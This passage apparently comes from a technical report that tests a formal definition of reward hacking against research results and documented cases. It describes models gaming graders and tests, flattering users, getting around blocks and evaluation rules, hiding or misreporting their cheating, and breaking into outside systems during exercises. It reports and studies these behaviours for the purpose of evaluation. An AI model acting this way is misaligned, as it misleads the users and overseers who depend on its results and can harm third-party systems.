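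Researchers differ over how general the rise and fall in true reward is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this pattern, and cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For instance, a proxy that always scores answers exactly 5 points too high does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. Pan and colleagues' four harmless proxies also support Wahi's argument. A rise and fall is common enough that a tester should look for it, but a faulty reward function alone doesn't prove harm to the objective.

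The size of the loss may also depend on how capable agents become. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) regard most known examples of reward hacking as benign. But they prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective tends to produce a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results, which resembles stopping at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curves. It is an open question how closely real systems meet these conditions.

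### Whether a true reward exists

All these definitions compare returns under a true reward, and critics doubt that there is one. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary of Skalse and colleagues' paper written by one of its authors, explicitly assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars deny that a reward can encode human values.

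The experiments give the critics some support. Gao and colleagues' gold score comes from another reward model, and they note that even human judges sometimes prefer answers that only appear to match what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues' "true" reward is also a reward model, and they didn't train a language model on it because they found that it could itself be hacked.

The insulin simulator is an even clearer case. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the position of a patient who can't afford much insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but made health the true reward and cost the proxy. An agent that keeps the patient healthy at great expense therefore counts as hacking its reward in the first study but as performing well in the second. The "true" reward is only the function the researchers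 chose as the objective, so whether the agent is reward hacking depends on who sets the objective.

This is a serious problem for the theorems, which need a true return for every possible policy, but less so for clause 3.1.65, which needs only a comparison between what the agent did and the baseline. The owner of the cleaning robot can't put a number on every possible state of the room, but can still say that removing 8 units of dirt is better than removing none. Some comparisons will have no clear answer, especially when an agent does better in one respect and worse in another, and the clause can't settle those cases. For the rest, Wahi sensibly advises treating the true reward as an idealisation and stating what the independent measurement measured.

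### When the reward rises and nothing else changes

Some exploits raise the score without making the work any worse. Wahi describes a system for identifying defects in which an automated process repeatedly revised a language model's instructions and another model judged the resulting explanations. One revision copied vocabulary that the judge rated highly, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The share of reported defects that were real (the system's precision) didn't change.

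If precision was the objective, this case falls outside both formal definitions, which require the true reward to fall. A strict reading of clause 3.1.65 also excludes it, because there is no detriment to an objective that is unchanged. Wahi still treats such cases as reward hacking, and regards a fall in true performance as one sign of it rather than a requirement.

One argument for including them is that the effort could have gone into an honest revision, which might have raised precision, and the exploit is a loss compared with that revision. This argument needs evidence that a better alternative was available, because otherwise every failure to improve would count as a detriment. Nobody knows whether the process would have found one.

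A stronger argument is that people may rely on the score. If the owners saw 80% and stopped checking the reports, more mistakes would get through, and the false score would have harmed the objective. A tester could look for this harm by asking what decisions relied on the score. If none did, the accurate finding is that the system exploited its judge and that the score is invalid, but not that it hacked its reward as the clause defines it.

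## How reward hacking differs from other failures

Many failures look like reward hacking to someone who sees only a poor result or a suspiciously good score. Clause 3.1.65 can usually distinguish them, because most other failures don't meet all four of its conditions: an agent acts, a reward function scores its actions, those actions gain reward, and the original objective suffers.

### Side effects

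A side effect is harm to something the stated goal left out. In the 2021 syllabus, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car meant to travel as safely and with as little fuel as possible. The car meets this goal but drives so slowly that its passengers become extremely annoyed. The cleaning robot's broken vase is another example, and it does not meet the fourth condition unless the owners' objective included the vase.

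One way to tell reward hacking from a side effect is to ask whether the reward depended on the harm. "Careless" would still have earned 9 points if the owner had locked the vase in a cupboard, but "cover" would have earned nothing if the owner had rolled up the rug. The syllabus's car is a borderline case, since driving slowly presumably saves the fuel and a faster car would lose reward. If the car's makers also wanted a reasonable journey time, as a taxi company surely would, the slow car is hacking its reward. The syllabus's description of the slow driving as a side effect is right only if the stated goal is the whole objective.

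### Specification gaming

Anthropic uses "specification gaming" for cases where a model satisfies the letter of its training but not necessarily the spirit. Many writers also apply the term to systems that never learned from rewards. Suppose the owner buys a second robot that has no reward function and only carries out typed commands. When told to leave nothing on the floor, it piles the shoes, toys and dirt on the bed. This is specification gaming, but it does not meet the second and third conditions.

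"Cover" is both specification gaming and reward hacking, as are most familiar examples. Reward tampering can be an exception, because a robot that rewrites its points rule hasn't met even the literal wording of the rule its designers wrote.

### Overfitting and leaked answers

A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Suppose the cleaning robot trained in a single room where the dirt always lay by the door, and it learned to drive to the door and pick up whatever was there. In a new room with the dirt under the window, it picks up nothing and gets no reward, so the third condition fails.

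Dussa-Zieger and colleagues advise developers to test a finished model on independent data, and to consider another model if the results are much lower than during development. Developers could detect the overfitted robot this way, but not "cover", because it scores 10 in any room with a large enough rug.

If an exam's questions and answers happen to be in a model's training data, the model can recite the answers and get a score that overstates its ability. This undermines the evaluator's objective, but the score of an exam taken after training isn't strictly a reward function. The model also did nothing to obtain the answers, unlike the models that Scale AI caught searching for them online. However, if a developer uses the leaked questions as reinforcement learning tasks, reciting the answers earns the reward meant for solving the problems. All four conditions can then hold if the developer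 wanted a model that could solve new problems.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and uses the platform game CoinRun. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes how an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right. In levels where the coin was elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but no longer went for the coin.

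In training, the agent earned reward and collected the coin, so it met the objective. In the new levels, it ran past the coin, so it failed the objective but also earned no reward for doing so. The third and fourth conditions therefore never held at the same time.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the requirement that the model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, and extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any system that learns. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), nobody could yet show conclusively that the published examples involved a learned goal. An agent with the wrong goal often performs badly in other ways too, which makes it look merely incompetent.

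Reward hacking can turn into this failure. Suppose the robot learned during training to hide dirt, and the company then corrected the points rule. If the robot kept hiding dirt without further training, doing so would now lower its reward, so it would no longer be reward hacking.

### Flattery

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, or praise work that doesn't deserve it. Researchers call this sycophancy, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classes it as a major form of reward hacking. If the people whose ratings supply the reward tend to prefer answers that affirm their own views, the reward model will also favour agreement, whether or not it is accurate.

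In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model can learn a bias from people's comparisons, and the training that follows can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) separates these two steps. In the toy training loop used for the cleaning robot, suppose the reward model gives a correct answer 1.0 and a flattering wrong answer 1.1, and the language model starts out giving each half the time. After 30 rounds, it gives the flattering answer about 95% of the time. The paper proposes choosing the policy closest to what ordinary training would produce, among those no more sycophantic than the model was before RLHF.

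On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes weakened the main reward signal.

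On that account, the update meets all four conditions. The model's answers earned reward, partly from the ratings, and users got worse help. Flattery wouldn't count as reward hacking if a model had merely copied it from human writing before any reinforcement learning. It also wouldn't count if the developer's real aim had been to please people, because the model would then have met the objective.

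### Plain inability

Some systems fail because they can't do the task. A robot whose gripper keeps dropping the dirt removes little of it and earns few points, so its failure doesn't meet the third condition for reward hacking.

The difference affects which fixes work. A better gripper would help a clumsy robot, but it would only help a robot that hides dirt to hide it faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and the reward they will bring. Better predictions of outcomes should make the agent less clumsy, but they also help it pursue the wrong thing more competently if its reward estimates are biased.

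The table assumes that the car was trained on a reward for safety and fuel economy, and that the reward function keeps running when a trained agent moves to a new setting.

| Failure | Agent acts? | Reward function scores it? | Gains reward? | Original objective suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt under the rug ("cover") | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Broken vase | yes | yes | yes | only if it included the vase |
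| Slow car | yes | yes | yes | only if it included journey time |
| Command-following robot that fills the bed | yes | no | no | yes |
| Overfitted robot in a new room | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Leaked answers in a final exam | yes | no | no | yes |
| Coin agent in training | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Coin agent after the coin moves | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Flattery trained on ratings | yes | yes | yes | yes |
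| Plain inability | yes | yes | no | yes |

### How a hack might teach wider misconduct

Misalignment is a broader idea than any of these failures. A misaligned system acts against what its developers or users want, whether or not a reward is involved. Reward hacking is one form of it, and some researchers think it can also cause others. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a hack earns reward, training strengthens whatever produced the hack.
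2. A narrow trick could have produced it, but so could a general readiness to cheat.
3. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat often lie and cover things up as well.
4. Training on hacks may therefore strengthen a whole character, which then shows itself in situations that have nothing to do with the reward.

This kind of spread is called "emergent misalignment". *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then also lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. One interpretation reported in the paper is that the narrow training produces a broadly misaligned persona. The question is whether misalignment also spreads this way when a model learns to hack a reward.

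### Evidence from training

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the design, which they rebuilt at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic researchers first taught a model about certain hacks, either through its instructions or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the hacks worked. One of the hacks makes a program quit with a success code.

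Models that learned to hack went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to the training. The six tests included whether a model would disrupt a system that monitors it and whether it would frame a colleague. Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training based on human feedback. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled a chat but persisted when the models worked as agents, with up to 70% of the original effect remaining on some tests.

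Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four openly available models, because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's model or its training. All four learned to hack when their instructions described the hacks, even though the instructions also told them not to use them. Wider misconduct was much less consistent. When the models knew about the hacks only from documents, two of the four learned to hack, with these results:

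| Model | Misconduct, average of six tests | Misconduct, framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the effect comes from one test, framing a colleague, which contributes nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the first row. Each model had a comparison version trained the same way but with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B clearly did worse than its comparison version, but the result for Olmo 7B is less certain because its comparison version had also drifted towards misconduct.

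OpenAI had found a more limited spread of misbehavior in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The researchers trained two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on the same kind of programming tasks. By the end, the copy whose grader missed changes to the tests tried to hack about 80% of the time, while the copy with a strict grader almost never tried. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. But the hacking copy was more likely to confidently answer questions that required a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. Both behaviors are misconduct, but they are closer to cheating on a task than to framing a colleague.

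*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used simpler tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes these tasks as single requests that reveal an exploitable way of grading the answer. One asks for a thank-you note and explains that the score depends on the number of phrases like "grateful". A model hacks this task by filling the note with such phrases, which harms nobody.

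Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of such hacks, and the models went on to hack in new tasks. Some also became misaligned in other ways. The training used imitation and no reward function, so it wasn't reward hacking under clause 3.1.65. The results still suggest that a model can learn bad behavior from hacks that do almost no direct harm.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is acceptable

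If the argument is right, the harm comes less from the hack than from what it implies about the model's character, so changing that implication should reduce the harm. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues report that wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

The technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests a mechanism, based on experiments in which models learned from examples instead of rewards. Instructing a model to show a bad trait makes it show more of that trait straight away. Training then needs to change the model's general behavior less, and the model may learn to show the trait only when instructed to.

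Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When later tests included that instruction, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own lies, and about 22% if it had trained on another model's. In another model, including written reasoning in the training also reduced the rate of misaligned answers, from about 18% to 3%. Anthropic very probably trained its models on their own answers and with written reasoning, so they may be less affected. However, none of these experiments eliminated the misaligned answers.

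The benefit has also been hard to reproduce. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on Olmo 7B, and the versions that produced the most misconduct on two of the tests were meant to inoculate the model. They caution that the training settings may have suppressed misconduct generally, so the experiment is weak evidence against Anthropic's result.

Teaching a model good rules beforehand doesn't seem to be enough to prevent reward hacking. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. After the same coding training, the original model's hacking rate on one set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the versions with the constitution learned to hack too. Adding a reward for following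 the constitution didn't reduce the hacking. On simple written tasks like the thank-you note, the versions with the constitution still hacked less than the original model, but monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking can spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. Correct code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade treating the test as a special case. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the fault. The study had 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows results for that model from four of the experiments.

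| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| nothing, working alone | 7% |
| a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| the same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The agents may have copied a cheat because it showed them code that passed, or because "accepted" seemed to give permission. Vaid's results support both explanations. Agents often copied cheats that had been rejected, which showed them a method but gave no permission. And 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading only that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no example to copy.

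Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Nothing in the models changed, so these results don't show that cheating changed the agents' character. Whether cheating carried over to new problems also depended on memory. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

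Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates could be quite different for other kinds of work.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that researchers set up the training to produce hacking. They described the hacks to the models, left the weaknesses unfixed and, in Vaid's case, planted most of the first cheats. Results from Golechha and colleagues support this objection. In two of their four models, training on documents about hacks increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning, although Anthropic had seen no such effect. Some of the misconduct may therefore come from reading about hacking rather than doing it.

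The comparison versions partly address this, because they had the same preparation and differed only in whether the hacks worked. Golechha and colleagues also note that text about reward hacking could easily get into a model's ordinary training data, and may already have. As for planted cheats, a third of Vaid's agents cheated in the first round of one team experiment, before they had seen any teammate's work.

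The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that an agent found for itself. The agents were writing mathematical proofs for a program to check. One found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

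The objection doesn't rule out the effect, but it makes any estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training less reliable. Experiments that find no spread are also less likely to be published.

A second objection is that the tests are artificial. A model that frames a fictional colleague may be treating the scenario as a story. But artificial tests can also hide misconduct. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a reward-hacking model it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well, though the differences were small and they tested only two models. Dubiński and colleagues found a larger difference in GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code. It gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but about 22% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked for a code-like format.

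Anthropic reported four incidents in 2026 in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real.

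These incidents show that harmful behaviour also occurs outside fictional tests, but they are much weaker evidence that reward hacking causes it. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause. The kind of biased reasoning it blamed appeared in its reinforcement learning runs but didn't become more common as training went on.

It is well established that learning to hack can make a model misbehave in other situations. It is much less clear whether this usually happens. It seems to depend on the model, what it had already learned about hacking, and how closely the new situation resembles the training.

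### Consequences for the definition

Clause 3.1.65 covers only harm to the original objective. If a model passes its coding tests by making programs quit early, the harm is that the code doesn't work. The clause doesn't cover the same model later framing a colleague, because that earns no reward and isn't what broke the code. The later misconduct is more like the broken vase, except that the training process caused it and the developers' goal for that process didn't address it.

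A developer could try to make the clause apply by stating a wider objective, such as "write working code and remain honest in all other work". The hack might then count as harming that objective, if someone could show that it led to the dishonesty. Showing this requires a comparison with a model trained without the hack, which outside testers can rarely get.

The size of the detriment is therefore a poor guide to how serious a hack is. A thank-you note full of the word "grateful" does almost no harm, yet training on such examples made some models worse in other ways. Likewise, two models that learned the same hack and wrote the same broken code would count the same under the clause, even if one had learned through inoculation that the hack was allowed and behaved far better elsewhere.

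It makes sense to report the hack under the clause and treat it as a reason to run separate tests for deception and sabotage, including some in settings that resemble the task where the hack occurred. Extending the clause to cover deception and sabotage would be a mistake. A tester can check whether a program works, but a definition that also required judging the model's character would be much harder to apply.

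## Documented cases checked against the definition

The famous early cases of reward hacking mostly fit clause 3.1.65 well. An agent acted, a reward function scored it, the agent gained reward, and the original objective suffered. Most of the recent cases come from tests of finished language models and are harder to place. The score in such a test may never be used for training, so it is unclear whether it counts as a reward function. Much of the reported cheating also failed, so the agent did not gain reward as the definition requires.

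### Three early cases

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

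The CoastRunners case meets all four conditions. The reward was the score and the objective was to finish the race, but the agent collected points instead of finishing. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning algorithms handle racing games, so the benchmark score alone would have made this agent look like an excellent racer.

Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) attribute the fault in CoastRunners to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent on the way to a goal so that it can start learning before it reaches the goal by luck. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, that means the agent gains points for moving to a better position and loses the same number for moving back, so a full circle earns nothing. The rewards in CoastRunners were not potential-based, because the agent earned points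 on every circle.

The second case, from Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), is a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short video clips. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the hand as a digital claw hovering in front of a ball. The judges mistook this for a grasp, and the reward model trained on their judgments rewarded the claw for hovering without holding the ball. The case meets all four conditions if the objective was to grasp the ball rather than appear to grasp it.

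Both of those agents ran in simulations. Krakovna and colleagues also keep a public list of such cases, which includes a real vacuum cleaner. A hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba and wanted it to move around without bumping into things. The reward went up with speed and down whenever the bumper sensors registered a hit. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back.

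The first three conditions clearly hold for the Roomba. The fourth very probably does, since a robot that travels fast in the one direction where it can't detect contact is likely to hit the furniture. But the evidence is a short social media post with no count of collisions, so the harm is an inference.

### Language models during training

Language models also provide clear cases when the hacking happens in training, because the score then certainly changes the model. One example is ChatGPT's fixation on goblins. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's April 2026 explanation, OpenAI wanted to give its models more personality and built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. Answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures scored higher than comparable answers that didn't, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train newer models, which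 picked up the habit.

The reward here was the reward model's score, and the objective was an appealing, nerdy character. The models mentioned goblins, and the reward model rewarded them for it. Only the detriment to the objective is open to argument. An occasional goblin might suit a nerdy character quite well, but a fixation that several models shared can't have been what OpenAI intended.

More familiar examples come from coding. Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, published in a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues. In one excerpt, the model considers making a verification function always return true. In another, it notices that the tests only call the main program and check the result, and decides to report success without running the simulation. If the code passed, these runs meet all four conditions, because the tests supplied the reward and the developers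 wanted programs that worked. They also fit a fairly strict reading of "to maximise", because the model wrote that it was trying to satisfy the test.

The Qwen team develops language models at the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Rogero, the team blocked its coding agents from taking certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where an agent can find existing answers. The agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Only the successful attempts meet the third condition, because the failed ones gained no reward. Training would then have made the successful attempts more common.

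Rogero also counts a case that falls outside clause 3.1.65. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that a model trained to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The model learned from labelled examples, chose no actions and had no reward function. As with the Roomba, a measure stood in for something else, and Rogero's wider usage is reasonable for a general review. A tester who works from the clause should call it a different kind of failure, much like that of the cleaning robot that had learned to look for dirt only by the door.

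### METR's tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, did a lot to bring the term into reports on finished models. One of its experiments varied the wording of the instructions. Rogero reprints the results:

| Wording | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| original instructions | 80% |
| use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| please do not cheat | 80% |
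| please do not reward hack | 70% |
| the script will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table is better evidence that no wording came close to stopping the behaviour than it is of differences between the wordings. Every figure is a multiple of five, which would fit as few as 20 runs per wording, and with so few runs a gap between 70% and 95% could be mostly chance.

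The last wording states the original objective more fully than almost any other on record. It says who will use the script, what for, and that they need techniques they can adopt in their own training. A script that only appears fast would not help them. So the fourth condition holds, and the model can't have lacked information about what the user wanted.

The second condition is disputed, because METR's scores didn't train the models. The third varies from run to run, because some attempts failed.

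METR found further cases in 2026. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by trying to obtain the grading rubric. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same test system. METR concluded that the results were not a robust measure of what the model could do. The cheating clearly damaged the evaluator's objective in that case, because METR had set out to measure the model's ability.

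### CAISI's review of its own logs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a language model to search records of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman sort the findings into two categories in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In solution contamination, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score well without doing the intended task.

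| Benchmark | What the models did | Category | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | found answers or walkthroughs online | solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | looked up later versions of the code | solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | switched off checks, or wrote code to suit the tests | grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | grader gaming | 4.8% |

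The shares count only successful cheating, and they are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. They also average over models that behaved differently. In the third row, all five cases came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was about 1%. CAISI found no such case in the other models it checked. Both code look-ups in the second row came from o3.

On CVE-Bench, five models from two companies cheated successfully, and several of them found the same loopholes in the same tasks. This suggests that the cheating reflects flaws in the tasks as much as the behavior of the models. CAISI had only 15 tasks in this set, so a few with loopholes could raise the cheating rate for the whole benchmark.

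The two categories look alike in a table of scores, but they harm the objective in different ways. In one of the SWE-bench cases, the task was to fix whatever made a check in the software fail under certain conditions. The model disabled the check instead. The tests passed but the software was still broken, so the case meets the fourth condition whether the objective was a working repair or an accurate measurement.

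Solution contamination meets the fourth condition only because of the evaluator's purpose. CAISI wanted to find out whether the model could work out the repair unaided, and copying the repair from a later version of the software undermined that objective. If the objective had been to fix the program, copying would not have undermined it, because the copied repair probably works. In everyday work, the same look-up might be good practice.

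CVE-Bench is a borderline case. An agent must show it can exploit a particular flaw by causing a set effect on a target server. Some agents caused the effect in a cruder way. The effect was real, and an actual attacker might not care which method worked. But the score no longer measured skill at exploiting that flaw, which was what the evaluators wanted to test.

None of CAISI's cases shows whether the second condition is met, for the same reason that METR's don't. If the graders count as reward functions, the successful cases meet the other three conditions.

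Failed attempts were far more common. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing Cybench answers without solving the puzzle. All 14 did so at least once, some on most of their attempts, and no guess was right. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified (o4-mini did so eight times), but the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. These attempts gained nothing, so they fail the third condition, but a tester would still want to know about them because a weaker grader might have accepted them.

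Anthropic checked its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. According to Rogero, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Two attempts succeeded and sixteen failed. If the definition is read as requiring a gain, only the two successful attempts could count as reward hacking.

CAISI's low figures may not hold for newer models. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. The comparison with CAISI's 0.1% is rough because the benchmarks and models were different. Cursor's percentage also covers only successful runs, while CAISI's covers all of them, and Cursor relied on an AI auditor's judgement,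 while people at CAISI confirmed each case. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

### Forbidden shortcuts in the UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs security tests in which a model must find a hidden string, called a flag, inside a simulated environment. Each task has a defined scope and a set of rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts a run as cheating if the model took an action that was out of scope or that the rules forbade, in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

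| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Common tactics included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The rates are again lower bounds.

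The objective is clearer here than in most evaluations because AISI had written down the limits. A model that breaks them hasn't done the task AISI set, even if it returns the correct flag. It is much less clear whether breaking them raised the model's score, because AISI's rates cover attempts and don't separate those the scorer accepted from those it rejected. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheat has inflated one. The published rates therefore measure rule-breaking, and an unknown share of it would qualify as reward hacking under the clause if the flag scorer counted as a reward function.

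In one run, AISI had set up the task wrongly, and it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The run fails the third condition because the model gained no reward. A successful web search for a puzzle answer may meet that condition.

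AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

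A tester who took "to maximise" to require an aim would therefore have to leave many of AISI's cases undecided.

AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and suspects that the details of training matter more. Rogero notes that Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among the GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench benchmark, more capable models also hacked more, except among the Claude models. On SpecBench, another benchmark, more capable models hacked less.

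### Rates for newer models

Developers publish a system card with most major models, a document that reports on their abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tasks that no honest solution can complete, so any apparent success must be a hack. An outside summary of the card gives these rates, with the older Opus 4.6 for comparison:

| Task and model | Hacked, no warning | Hacked, told not to |
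|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible coding, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer use, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Impossible computer use, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model hacked less in every column, and a warning reduced its hacking more. Opus 4.6 had a higher hacking rate on the computer tasks with the warning than without it, an odd result that may be noise.

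Impossible tasks make hacks easy to spot, but they complicate the fourth condition. An agent that avoids the exploit can't produce a working program either, so the hack doesn't reduce the number of working programs. It does mislead the user, because the agent hands over something that looks finished instead of reporting that the task can't be done. Whether this meets the condition depends on whether the objective included an accurate account of the outcome, which it would for almost any real user.

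Figures from ordinary use are much lower. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model took some unwanted actions to complete the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low in severity. Neither finding can be checked against the clause without knowing what scored the model and whether the action raised the score.

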